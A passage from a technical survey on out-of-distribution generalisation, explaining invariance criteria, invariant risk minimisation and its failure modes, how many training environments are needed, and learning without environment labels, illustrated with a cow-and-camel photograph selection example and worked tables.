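Once we know e, S adds nothing about the label, so it can't carry more information about the label than e does. If z satisfies sufficiency, the right side is zero, and so is the concept shift.

The result still applies to a collector who selects by animal and background if S selects whole environments instead of single photographs, even though a keeping rate that varies within a single collection seems to violate the premise. Federici and colleagues treat the coloured digits this way. Two environments enter the training data, a third with the reversed colour correlation does not, and S depends only on e. We can likewise treat the two collectors' photographs as training environments and the first collector's discarded pile as a third environment.

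The guarantee requires the recorded e to capture everything systematic about the selection. Suppose both collectors keep 90% of photographs where the shape agrees with the animal and 10% of the others, but nobody records this. A cow-like shape then indicates a cow 96% of the time in both collections, compared with 75% in the population. C satisfies sufficiency exactly, but the guarantee does not apply because S depends on more than e.

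Even if the premise holds, two further conditions must also hold. First, a sufficient representation must exist. If the share of cows differs between environments, even a constant z violates sufficiency, because the probability of a cow given that constant changes with the environment. Second, a criterion satisfied in the training environments must also be satisfied in the others. In an example from Federici and colleagues, the training locations have no cows on sand and no camels on grass. The background then satisfies all three criteria, and no value of λ can remove it.

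Separation has a guarantee with a weaker premise, because selection may also depend on the label:

I(Y; S | z) ≤ I(Y; S) + I(e; z | Y)

The term I(Y; S) measures how much selection changes the label proportions. If selection leaves them unchanged and z satisfies separation, the concept shift is zero. If selection changes them, a learner who knows the label proportions in the test data can correct the log-odds, as with the collector who favours cows. A constant representation always satisfies separation, but in some problems no other representation does.

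Independence has no comparable guarantee. It removes the covariate shift of z when selection depends only on e, but it allows the label's probabilities given z to change. For example, the two collectors have rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. Grass appears in half of each collection, and so do cow-like shapes, so A and C each satisfy independence. The pair (A, C) does not, because A and C match in 70% of one collection and 65% of the other. Among non-random functions of A and C, only A alone, C alone and constants satisfy independence exactly. The training loss then favours A, which is more accurate than C on the pooled data, so enforcing independence would remove the invariant feature and keep the spurious one.

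### Which criteria the core feature satisfies

For these two collectors, C satisfies both sufficiency and separation, and A satisfies neither, but the two criteria give different results under other selection rules. Each cell in the table shows the percentage in the first environment, then the second. C satisfies a criterion if the two percentages are equal. In every row, shape agrees with the animal 75% of the time before selection.

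| Selection depends on | Keeping rates in the two environments | Independence: cow-like shapes among all animals | Sufficiency: cows among cow-like shapes | Separation: cow-like shapes among cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 for cow-like and 0.2 for camel-like shapes; then reversed | 80%, 20% | 75%, 75% | 92%, 43% |
| Y | 0.8 for cows and 0.2 for camels; then reversed | 65%, 35% | 92%, 43% | 75%, 75% |
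| Y and A | 0.9 if they match and 0.1 if not; then 0.8 and 0.2 | 50%, 50% | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% |
| Y and C | 0.9 if they match and 0.1 if not; then 0.8 and 0.2 | 50%, 50% | 96%, 92% | 96%, 92% |

If environments select on the core feature, C satisfies sufficiency but not separation. An animal with a cow-like shape is equally likely to be a cow in both environments, but selection has removed most of the camel-like cows from the first, so the distribution of shapes among cows differs. A method that enforces separation would therefore penalise C. If environments select on the label, C satisfies separation but not sufficiency, so a method that enforces sufficiency would penalise it.

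In the last row, selection on the label and the shape together makes C's relation to the label unstable but doesn't change C's overall distribution. A learner who checked only independence would therefore miss this instability.

Federici and colleagues designed two variants of the coloured digits that correspond to the first two rows. One variant changes how often the digits 0 to 4 appear, to 60% in the first training environment and 20% in the second. For the digit, I(Y; e | z) is zero and I(e; z | Y) is 0.048 nats. The other variant changes the share of one label in the same way, which swaps the two values. The penalties are small because mutual information grows slowly at first, but with a large enough λ either penalty would remove the digit from the representation.

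A method may fail to enforce even the right criterion. Federici and colleagues also optimised each criterion directly, which these data allow because only colour and digit matter. When the environments differed in their digits, directly enforcing sufficiency worked, but IRM ended far from that solution. They attribute this partly to the difference between IRM and full sufficiency, and partly to gradients that became too small to change the representation.

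### Constraints for recorded attributes

When the data include the spurious attribute A, such as a label for each photograph's background, a method can constrain the relation between z and A instead of that between z and e. Kaur and colleagues derive the correct constraint from the causal diagram. They take the core feature C to be the cause of the label, list the independences that C satisfies in the diagram, and require z to satisfy them too.

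| Relation between attribute and label | Example | C independent of A | C independent of A given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: no relation | Hospital, when the label is a tumour in a tissue image | Yes | Yes |
| Causal: the label causes the attribute | Background in Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers pasted water birds mostly onto water | No | Yes |
| Confounded: a hidden factor causes both | A patient lying down for a scan, because of severe illness | Yes | No |
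| Selected: selection links the two | Backgrounds in the 0.9 and 0.1 collection | No | Yes |

When the label causes the attribute A, or selection links the label and A, C and A are dependent only through the label, so conditioning on the label makes them independent. When a hidden factor causes both the label and A, the label is a collider, so conditioning on it makes C and A dependent.

No constraint on A in the table is correct for all four relations. Constraining on the environment instead of the attribute doesn't solve the problem, because the environment may be correlated with the core features. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any algorithm with one fixed constraint fails on some dataset, even if there is only one spurious attribute. By "fails" they mean that the algorithm can't learn a predictor with the same risk, or average loss, across all the distributions that the causal diagram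 allows. Their theorem doesn't establish how common such datasets are.

If the core features might differ between environments, the remedy is to apply the correct constraint within each environment. For a causal or selected attribute A, the representation z must be independent of A given both the label Y and the environment e. The CACM algorithm chooses its constraints this way and adds a penalty for each, but the user has to specify how each attribute relates to the label.

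Requiring z to be independent of A is the wrong constraint for the collector with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. C and A agree in 70% of the kept photographs, so the constraint penalises the use of C, the invariant feature. Among non-random functions of A and C, only constants and indicators of whether A and C match are exactly independent of A, and none of these carries information about the animal. With a small λ the model would retain part of C, but lowering the penalty would raise the training loss.

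Requiring independence given the label avoids this conflict, because C satisfies that constraint and A does not. For selected attributes, the theory also assumes that any errors in the core feature are unrelated to whatever drives the selection. The example meets this condition, because the shape is right 75% of the time whether or not the background matches the animal. The condition would fail if tall grass in the background hid the animals' legs. Kaur and colleagues classify six attributes from widely used datasets, but none is a selected attribute, so their list has no real-data example for this row.

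### Why the constraints are necessary but not sufficient

Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor must satisfy these constraints to have the same risk across the family of distributions in which the relation between A and Y varies but P(Y | C) does not. A predictor that violates a constraint C satisfies can't be a function of C alone, so it must depend on A. Its risk then differs between distributions with different relations between A and Y.

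The last step of the proof is rather quick. The predictor's output relates differently to the label in the two distributions, but the average loss can still be the same in both, so the argument depends on choosing a pair for which it differs. The theorem also depends on using log loss. It would be false for accuracy, because a small weight on the background can leave accuracy unchanged.

The constraints are not sufficient, because representations other than C can satisfy them. A constant satisfies all of them, although the training loss will normally rule it out. Unrecorded spurious features are a more serious problem. Suppose one photographer took most of the cow pictures and left a watermark in the corner. Within each class, cows or camels, the watermark is unrelated to the background. A representation containing only the watermark therefore satisfies the constraint for a selected attribute,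 and it may predict the training labels better than the animal's shape does. The constraint does not exclude the watermark, because the learner has no record of it.

### Matching the method to the causal structure

Usually the training data include labels for the environment but not for the spurious factors. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) works out which criterion is correct in this case. Its main example is a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which 11 clinics in Thailand used with varying success. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. These factors don't cause the disease, but they may be correlated with it, for example if staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight.

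One paper defines the invariant part of an image as everything that would stay the same if someone changed only the spurious factors. This is stronger than a statistical condition because it refers to what would have happened to the same image. The paper also assumes that a hidden common cause links the spurious factors to the label, and that only the distribution of this cause changes between environments. It proves that exactly three families of causal structure fit these assumptions, and that each family implies a different criterion for the invariant part.

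| Causal structure | Example | Criterion for the invariant part | What invariance guarantees in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the features | Eye disease and retinal photographs | Separation | Good predictions if label proportions change little |
| Confounded descendant: the invariant features cause the label, and other features may be its effects | Disease and a broad set of medical tests | Sufficiency | The same predictor is optimal everywhere |
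| Confounded outcome: the hidden cause affects the label, which doesn't affect the features | Whether readers find a review helpful | Independence | Nothing without further assumptions |

The collectors who select on animal and background fit the definition, although it doesn't mention selection. The hidden cause can take four values, one for each combination of animal and background, and each collector changes how often each value occurs. The animal still determines the distribution of shapes, so the structure is anti-causal and the correct criterion is separation. This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' constraint for selected attributes, which also holds the label fixed. Selection on the label and the shape together doesn't fit any of the three structures if the shape is meant to be invariant, because it changes both the distribution of shapes given the label and the distribution of labels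 given the shape.

A representation that does not depend on the spurious factors satisfies the invariance criterion that matches the problem's causal structure, but satisfying that criterion does not guarantee that a representation is free of those factors. Wang and Veitch therefore describe the correct criterion as a relaxation of the real goal. The wrong criterion can rule out the desired representation altogether and may make the model depend more on the spurious factors.

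One demonstration of this uses two binary features that behave like C and A. C matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. A matches it between 80% and 95% of the time in four training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The proportions of the two labels also vary between training environments, from 90:10 to 10:90. When the label causes C, IRM still relies on A and sometimes predicts the label A indicates even though C indicates the other. If the examples are first reweighted so that both labels count equally in each environment, IRM learns log-odds between 1.03 and 1.16 in favour of the label C indicates, close to the correct value of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

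When C causes the label and the distribution of C varies, the results are reversed. Ordinary IRM learns a coefficient of 1.1 for C and ignores A, while the reweighted version sets every coefficient to zero because reweighting destroys the invariance. For example, if 90% of shapes are cow-like in one environment and 10% in another, a cow-like shape might indicate a cow 75% of the time in both. After the two labels are given equal weight, it indicates a cow 56% of the time in the first environment and 88% in the second. People often balance labels routinely, and Wang and Veitch point out that this amounts to a causal assumption. The demonstration is small, but it separates the choice of criterion from the difficulties of training a large network.

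If the label proportions don't vary, the data can't show whether the label causes C or C causes the label, but the choice makes no difference in this example because both versions of IRM accept the same representations. The choice matters once the proportions vary, and one then has to know why they vary.

A representation can also be invariant without leading to accurate predictions. In the anti-causal case, the risk in a new environment equals the training risk with each example weighted by its label's new share divided by its old share. If cows go from 50% to 80% of the data, no example's weight exceeds 1.6, so the risk can rise by at most a factor of 1.6. There is no such limit in the confounded-outcome case. For instance, if readers of book reviews give more "helpful" votes than other readers, the relation between text and label will still differ between product types, even if the model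 ignores how upbeat the writer is.

Wang and Veitch use these results to explain why no method consistently beats ERM on benchmarks. They argue that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, but that evaluations often leave out methods that enforce separation. Their account is supported by an earlier comparison they cite, in which such methods consistently did better than methods that enforce independence. However, they classified the tasks after the results were known. They also leave open how often real shifts have an invariant part.

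Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, does not require knowing the causal structure. Wang and Veitch prove that it recovers the best invariant predictor under all three structures if the alterations cover every possible value of the spurious factors and change nothing else. In addition, either the model must give every altered copy of an image the same representation, or the label must not depend on any interaction between the core and spurious factors. These requirements are hard to meet when the spurious factors are unknown. Changing the brightness of a retinal photograph is safe but covers only the lighting, and changing the colours of a bird can make it look like a different species.

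## How many training environments are needed, and how different they must be

A learner can check an invariance criterion only in the training environments, and a spurious feature may happen to satisfy it there. In the cow and camel photographs, two collectors with different keeping rates were enough to show that the background was spurious. That example has only one spurious feature, but a real image has many, and a learner can combine them into new features that look stable. In a simple model, the number of environments needed to rule out such combinations is known exactly. Most of the theory concerns invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which aims at sufficiency.

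### The IRM objective

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which computes a prediction from those features. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, Arjovsky and colleagues pose the problem as

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that in every training environment e no other classifier on Φ has a lower loss than w

The sum is the ERM loss with each environment weighted equally, and IRM adds the constraint. For the two collectors, the constraint allows the animal's shape C, which predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both collections, and rules out the background A, which does so 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other.

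The constraint makes the problem hard to solve, because every candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ outputs the prediction, and w is a number that multiplies it. The derivative measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if we scaled all the predictions up or down slightly. It is zero if no such rescaling would reduce the loss in that environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

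Suppose a model uses only the background and assigns 85% probability to the matching animal, which is the correct frequency when the two collections are pooled. Multiplying its log-odds by a factor slightly above 1 would lower the loss on the first collector's data, and a factor slightly below 1 would lower it on the second's. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to this factor, taken at 1, are −0.087 and +0.087. Their squares sum to 0.015, so the penalty is 0.015λ. The model that uses C has no penalty, but its total loss before the penalty is 0.28 nats higher. It therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 19.

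Arjovsky and colleagues considered a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier, but it is discontinuous in their regression example, where X₁ causes Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. If Φ multiplies X₂ by a factor c, the least-squares coefficient on X₂ grows ever larger as c approaches zero, so the distance jumps at c = 0, the invariant solution. The derivative of the loss has no such jump. They also had to fix w, because otherwise the learner could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, driving the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction. For linear predictors, they prove that a single multiplier detects everything that a longer vector of linear weights would.

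### The counting condition

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse IRM in a model where the label y is +1 or −1 and both kinds of feature are normally distributed around a mean that depends on it:

invariant features: mean y·μ_c, variance σ_c², the same in every environment
spurious features: mean y·μₑ, variance σₑ², different in each environment

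The input is some function of these features from which one could in principle recover them, and the learner has unlimited data from E environments. Let d be the number of spurious dimensions. If the input is a linear function of the features and Φ is linear too, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that:

- if E > d, every Φ that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases
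- if E ≤ d and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some Φ satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has both a lower loss and a lower error rate in training than the best invariant predictor.

IRM's optimum is the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee that required somewhat more environments, but they did not establish what happens with fewer.

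Suppose two spurious features have independent unit-variance noise, and their means are (y, 0) in the first environment and (0, y) in the second, where y = ±1 is the label. Neither feature is stable, because each predicts the label in one environment and is pure noise in the other. Their sum, however, has mean y and variance 2 in both. For two normal distributions with means ±m and variance v, the log-odds are 2m/v times the observed value, so the best coefficient for the sum is 2 × 1/2 = 1 in both environments, and IRM's invariance constraint does not exclude it.

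Suppose the labels are balanced and we add one invariant feature with mean 0.5y and unit noise. Its best coefficient is also 1. The table shows results for a predictor whose log-odds are the invariant feature plus the sum.

| Environment | Spurious means for y = +1 | Best coefficient for the sum | Accuracy of invariant feature plus sum | Accuracy of invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
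| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 81% | 69% |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 | 81% | 69% |
| Third | (1, 1) | 2 | 93% | 69% |
| Test | (−1, −1) | −2 | 19% | 69% |

With only the first two environments, IRM and ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data both learn this predictor, so the environment labels provide no benefit. In the test environment, the sum usually predicts the wrong label, and accuracy falls to 19%.

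Training on the third environment as well prevents this, because the sum's best coefficient changes to 2 there. A learner that checked only for a drop in accuracy would miss the change, since the predictor is more accurate in the third environment than in the other two. No other nonzero combination satisfies the constraint either. When the noise is equal everywhere, a linear feature satisfies the constraint only if its mean given the label is the same in every environment. The feature a·z₁ + b·z₂ has mean a in the first environment, b in the second and a + b in the third, and these are equal only if a and b are both zero.

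With d + 1 environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues require that no environment's mean be a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. A third environment with mean (0.5, 0.5) violates this, and so does one with mean (3, −2), although that is far from the first two means. In both cases the sum of the features still has mean 1, so the third environment adds no information about that sum. Rosenfeld and colleagues also require the noise levels to vary in a certain way. The example has equal noise levels and so doesn't meet this condition, but the direct calculation shows that this does no harm here.

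Each additional environment removes one dimension from the space of spurious combinations that satisfy the constraint. With E environments and d spurious dimensions, d + 1 − E dimensions remain if E ≤ d, so four hospitals and 1,000 spurious dimensions leave 997. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor with no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the best invariant predictor in training. In the example, the sum alone does this, scoring 76% against 69%.

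Their simulation had three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM mostly matched ERM, including its collapse in accuracy when the experimenters reversed the spurious means. With more than six, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor, but training was unstable and often fell back to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

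### Non-linear representations

If Φ can be any function, adding environments no longer removes dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor. They draw a ball around each training environment's mean for each label, making the balls large enough to contain nearly all the training examples. The representation contains only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor is the same as ERM's.

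When the number of spurious dimensions, d, is large, almost no training example falls outside the balls. Examples typically lie at a distance of about √d from their mean. If each ball's radius is √2 times that distance, the share of examples outside is at most e^(−d/8), which is less than four in a million for d = 100. The IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny, and a learner would need a sample exponentially large in d to tell this predictor from the invariant one.

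In a test environment whose mean is far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the model makes the same predictions as ERM. Its error rate can reach about 97.5% if the spurious features are also strongly reversed in that environment and the training environments were similar to one another.

The theorem shows only that the penalised IRM objective permits such a predictor. A neural network trained by gradient descent may be unlikely to learn a function with a separate patch for each environment. Even so, a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a flexible model is invariant beyond the region its training data cover. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that ERM could be expected to do just as well as IRM if the training environments covered the possible test environments.

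### Where IRMv1 does worse than ERM

IRMv1 uses a single multiplier, which amounts to restricting w to linear functions. This weakens the constraint, because w then only has to outperform other linear classifiers. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' Gaussian model the best classifier is linear anyway, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the restriction can matter even with two binary features.

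In the photograph example, suppose the shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The background matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Labels and features are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the predictions for a cow-like shape (+1); those for a camel-like shape (−1) are their mirror image.

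| Method | Prediction when background agrees | Prediction when it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with one multiplier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The one-multiplier version depends on the background more than ERM does. In the environment where the background is right 75% of the time, the best predictions would be 0.93 when shape and background agree and 0.50 when they don't. The model is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. Scaling up its predictions would make the first error worse and the second better, and these effects cancel exactly, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the multiplier is zero. A non-linear classifier could still easily improve on these predictions.

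Adding more environments of this kind, even infinitely many, would not help. The derivative is a linear function of how often the background is right, so if it is zero at 80% and 75%, it is zero at every other rate. The one-multiplier condition therefore also holds in the test environment, where the model does worst.

These figures are for a version that enforces the one-multiplier constraint exactly, but Kamath and colleagues report that the problem persists in IRMv1. All three predictors follow the shape and are 90% accurate everywhere, so the failure affects only their confidence. The failure does not always occur. When the shape is right 75% of the time and the background is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, as for the two collectors, the one-multiplier version finds the same predictor as full IRM.

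### When new values appear

So far, the test environment has differed from the training environments in how often familiar feature values occur with each label, or in the means of features that could take any value. It may also contain feature values outside the support, the set of values that occurred in training. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) show in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this has more serious consequences for classification than for regression.

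In linear regression, the label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise. Enough data from any region where the features vary in every direction will determine the weights, which then apply everywhere. In linear classification, the label depends only on which side of a boundary the features lie. If the training data leave a gap around the boundary, they don't determine exactly where the boundary is.

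Suppose two measurements, x and y, describe an animal's shape, and all training cows lie near (1, 0) and all camels near (−1, 0). The rules "cow if x > 0" and "cow if x + y/2 > 0" both classify every training example correctly, but a new animal at (0.3, −1) is a cow by the first rule and a camel by the second. Adding more training environments doesn't show which rule is right if their animals also lie near these two points. Ahuja and colleagues prove that whenever the invariant features in training are bounded and leave such a gap between the classes, every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment that obeys the true rule. Ruling this out requires assuming that the invariant features take no new values at test time.

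New values of the spurious features cause a different failure. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals an invariant feature x₁, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature x₂ usually equals x₁ as well. Consider the classifier that predicts 1 if

(x₁ − ½) + 0.9 × (x₂ − ½) ≥ 0

The classifier is correct for all four combinations of feature values, so it has zero error in every environment where the features remain 0 or 1, and IRM does not rule it out when the loss counts errors. But if x₂ is 5 in a new environment, the classifier predicts 1 regardless of x₁.

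This example assumes that the invariant feature is fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once that feature is known. In the cow and camel photographs, the invariant feature is shape, which is only partially informative. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and background supplies part of the missing information. ERM therefore fails there even though all four combinations of shape and background occur in training.

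Ahuja and colleagues propose the information bottleneck for the fully informative case. Among predictors with a low enough loss, they choose the one whose output has the least entropy, which favours dropping x₂ because it adds variation without reducing the error. In the partially informative case, the bottleneck alone can drop the wrong feature, as with the first collector's photographs, where it keeps the background and drops the shape. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine it with the invariance constraint by adding a third term to the IRMv1 objective. This term is the variance of the model's output, which they use in place of entropy because entropy is hard to optimise.

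The table summarises the guarantees for linear models. For regression, the IRM guarantee also requires the environments to be in general position and to number more than twice the input dimensions.

| Task | Invariant features | New invariant values at test? | New spurious values at test? | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Either kind | Yes | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
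| Classification | Fully informative | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Fully informative | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classification | Partially informative | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partially informative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

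In theory, the combined method is the safest choice because one rarely knows which kind of invariant feature one has, but it is less dependable in practice. In a simulated classification task with fully informative features and three environments, ERM misclassified 42% of test examples and IRM 45%, while ERM with the bottleneck and the combined method made no errors. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck misclassified 2%, but the combined method misclassified 43%.

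### How different the environments must be

The theorems so far assume unlimited data, so even a slight difference between environments is enough. With finite data, the size of the difference matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study D-dimensional inputs in which an unknown k-dimensional subspace is invariant. They measure the difference between environments by γ, which in the simplest case is the largest gap between any two environments in the mean of any spurious feature.

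With n examples from each of E environments and a fixed γ, the smallest achievable squared distance between the estimated and the true subspace is proportional to

k(D − k) / (nE)

The numerator is the number of free parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace, and the denominator is the total number of examples. This is the usual rate for a well-behaved estimation problem, and Zhou and colleagues say they assumed good behaviour near the solution and did not derive it.

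They derive a more explicit result for the case where each spurious feature equals the label times an environment-specific factor, plus noise. The number of examples needed from each environment is then proportional to

k(D − k) / (Eγ²)

With less than half of this critical number, every estimator's worst-case error stays above a constant. With more than twice the number, some estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/(nEγ²). Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the data required. If the factors are the same in all environments, no amount of data identifies the invariant subspace.

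The environments must differ in every spurious direction, which a large γ does not guarantee. Zhou and colleagues check this with a matrix that sums the squared differences between environments in each direction, and assume that its smallest eigenvalue is at least proportional to γ². In the example with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), γ is 1, but the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the direction with eigenvalue 0 is the sum of the two features. Adding an environment with mean (1, 1) raises the smallest eigenvalue to 1 without changing γ, whereas adding one with mean (3, −2) instead raises γ to 3 but leaves the smallest eigenvalue at 0.

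For this matrix to have no zero eigenvalue, the environments must outnumber the spurious dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. Here the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure. Simulations with 16 spurious and 4 invariant features used four environments, although the counting condition would require 17. The learner only had to keep or drop whole features, which is easier than choosing among all their combinations. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the invariant share of the selected features from 20%, which is chance level, to 100%. In the example with means (1, 0) and (0, 1), a learner that could only keep or drop each spurious feature would need just those two environments, because each feature's mean changes between them.

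### A computational barrier

A learner may have enough data and environments to identify the invariant features and still be unable to find them in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues construct an example with only two environments. A hidden direction, involving only a few of many features, carries all the information that those features hold about the label. One further feature is spurious, and its link to the label changes between environments. An exhaustive search can find the hidden direction from a sample of polynomial size, but it takes exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm that came reasonably close to the hidden direction would contradict a computational hardness assumption.

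The assumption is that there is a sparse-recovery problem for which anyone can generate examples quickly without knowing the hidden direction, a moderate number of examples determines that direction, and no polynomial-time algorithm recovers it. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Computer scientists widely believe that planted clique is hard, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption follows from its hardness.

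The result is also narrow. The extra spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between the environments. All the difficulty lies in finding the hidden direction, which would be just as hard with a single environment and no extra feature. Comparing environments doesn't make such a search easy, but the theorem gives no reason to think that spurious correlations make it hard. Zhou and colleagues also list structures under which efficient methods work, for example when the correlation with the label visibly varies for every spurious feature but stays constant for every invariant one.

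### Learning without environment labels

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can then identify the invariant features from the inputs and labels alone. Its example has the same numbers as the two collectors' pooled photographs, in which the shape is right 75% of the time and the background 85%. The shape might have been right 75% of the time in both environments, and the background 90% in one and 80% in the other. Or the background might have been right 85% of the time in both, and the shape 80% in one and 70% in the other. Both possibilities produce exactly the same pooled data, but the invariant feature is the shape in the first and the background in the second. The theorem extends this to other distributions in which the spurious features are related to the label.

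Some methods try to infer the environments from the data. EIIL, for example, trains an ordinary model and then looks for groups of examples on which that model's behaviour differs. This works if the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on coloured digits and on a version in which the colour is invariant and the digit is spurious. Its test accuracy was 67.2% on the original and 17.8% on the modified version. IRM, trained with the environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%.

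Their own method, also called ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone recorded an example. It learns a function ρ that assigns each example to one of K groups on the basis of Z, with fractional assignments allowed. The objective is

loss of the shared classifier + λ · Σₖ (loss of the shared classifier in group k − loss of group k's own classifier)

The representation and the shared classifier minimise this quantity, while ρ and the groups' own classifiers maximise it. In effect, ρ learns the grouping that makes the current features look least stable.

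Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on Z in a fairly general setting. The objective implies that, for each spurious feature, some grouping based on Z must make the feature's relation to the label differ between groups, or the penalty will not fall on that feature. It also implies that no grouping based on Z may change the relation between the invariant features and the label, since ρ would select that grouping and the penalty would fall on the invariant features. If the two collectors worked in different months, the date would serve as Z. A variable recording whether shape and background agree would violate the second requirement, because in the pooled photographs shape gives the correct label 94% of the time when they agree and 35% when they disagree.

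Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use neither environments nor auxiliary variables. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far is both green and "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards, so why expect emeralds to be green after that date? Their answer is to prefer sparse hypotheses, which use few of the available features. "Green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the time.

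Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Aaronson, Lee and Li prove that, with a number of examples roughly proportional to

(V + k log n) / ε

every such rule that fits the training sample perfectly has, with high probability, an error of at most ε on the test distribution. Here V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the rules on k features are. The guarantee holds for every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by either the learned or the true rule, at most 2k in all. The other features can change in any way. A further theorem replaces exact matching with sufficient overlap, at the price of more data.

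The matching has to include the features that the learned rule uses. If x₂ is 0 throughout training and the true label is x₁, the rule "x₁, reversed if x₂ = 1" fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every test example where x₂ is 1. This premise does not remove the central difficulty of selection bias. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, "grass means cow" is as sparse as any rule about shape and fits the training data equally well. The theorem then guarantees success only where background and shape are still paired as they were in training.

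Aaronson and colleagues also have a version for noisy labels, which bounds the test error by

(lowest training error + lowest sum of training and test error for any one rule) / r + ε

where r measures how well the two distributions overlap on the relevant features. For the first collector's photographs and rules that use one feature, the learner picks the background, with a training error of 10%. On the discarded pile, the best single rule for both datasets follows the shape, with errors of 25% and 25%. Background and shape disagree in 30% of the kept photographs but 70% of the discarded ones, so r is 3/7. The bound is (0.1 + 0.5)/(3/7) = 1.4, which is no constraint at all on an error rate. The actual error is 90%.

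The two approaches therefore make different assumptions. ZIN allows the link between a spurious feature and the label to reverse, provided that Z can be used to detect the link's instability during training. The sparsity argument doesn't require such evidence, but it protects only against changes in features that neither rule uses. This doesn't conflict with Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because the guarantee for a sparse rule covers certain test distributions and doesn't imply that the rule's features are the invariant ones.

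The sparsity argument also requires a choice of what counts as a feature. Goodman pointed out that a culture that took "grue" as a basic term would find "green" complicated. Aaronson and colleagues respond with a version in which the true rule depends on a few unknown directions, each of which may combine all n features. The data required can then grow in proportion to n instead of log n. Allowing combinations also increases the number of environments needed. Two can be enough to reject spurious features one at a time, but rejecting every linear combination of d features takes d + 1.

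## Modelling the selection, and using features that shift

Looking for invariant features doesn't help if there are too few environments to identify them, or if every informative feature changes its relation to the label. One alternative is to model how the examples entered the data and correct for that selection. Another is to keep the unstable features and work out how much to trust them in each new environment.

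### Reweighting by the chance of selection

If we know each example's chance π of entering the data, we can give it the weight 1/π. An example with a chance of 0.1 then counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar examples that selection removed. On average, the weighted loss on the kept examples equals the loss in the full population:

E[S × loss / π] = E[loss]

Here S is 0 for discarded examples, so they drop out of the average.

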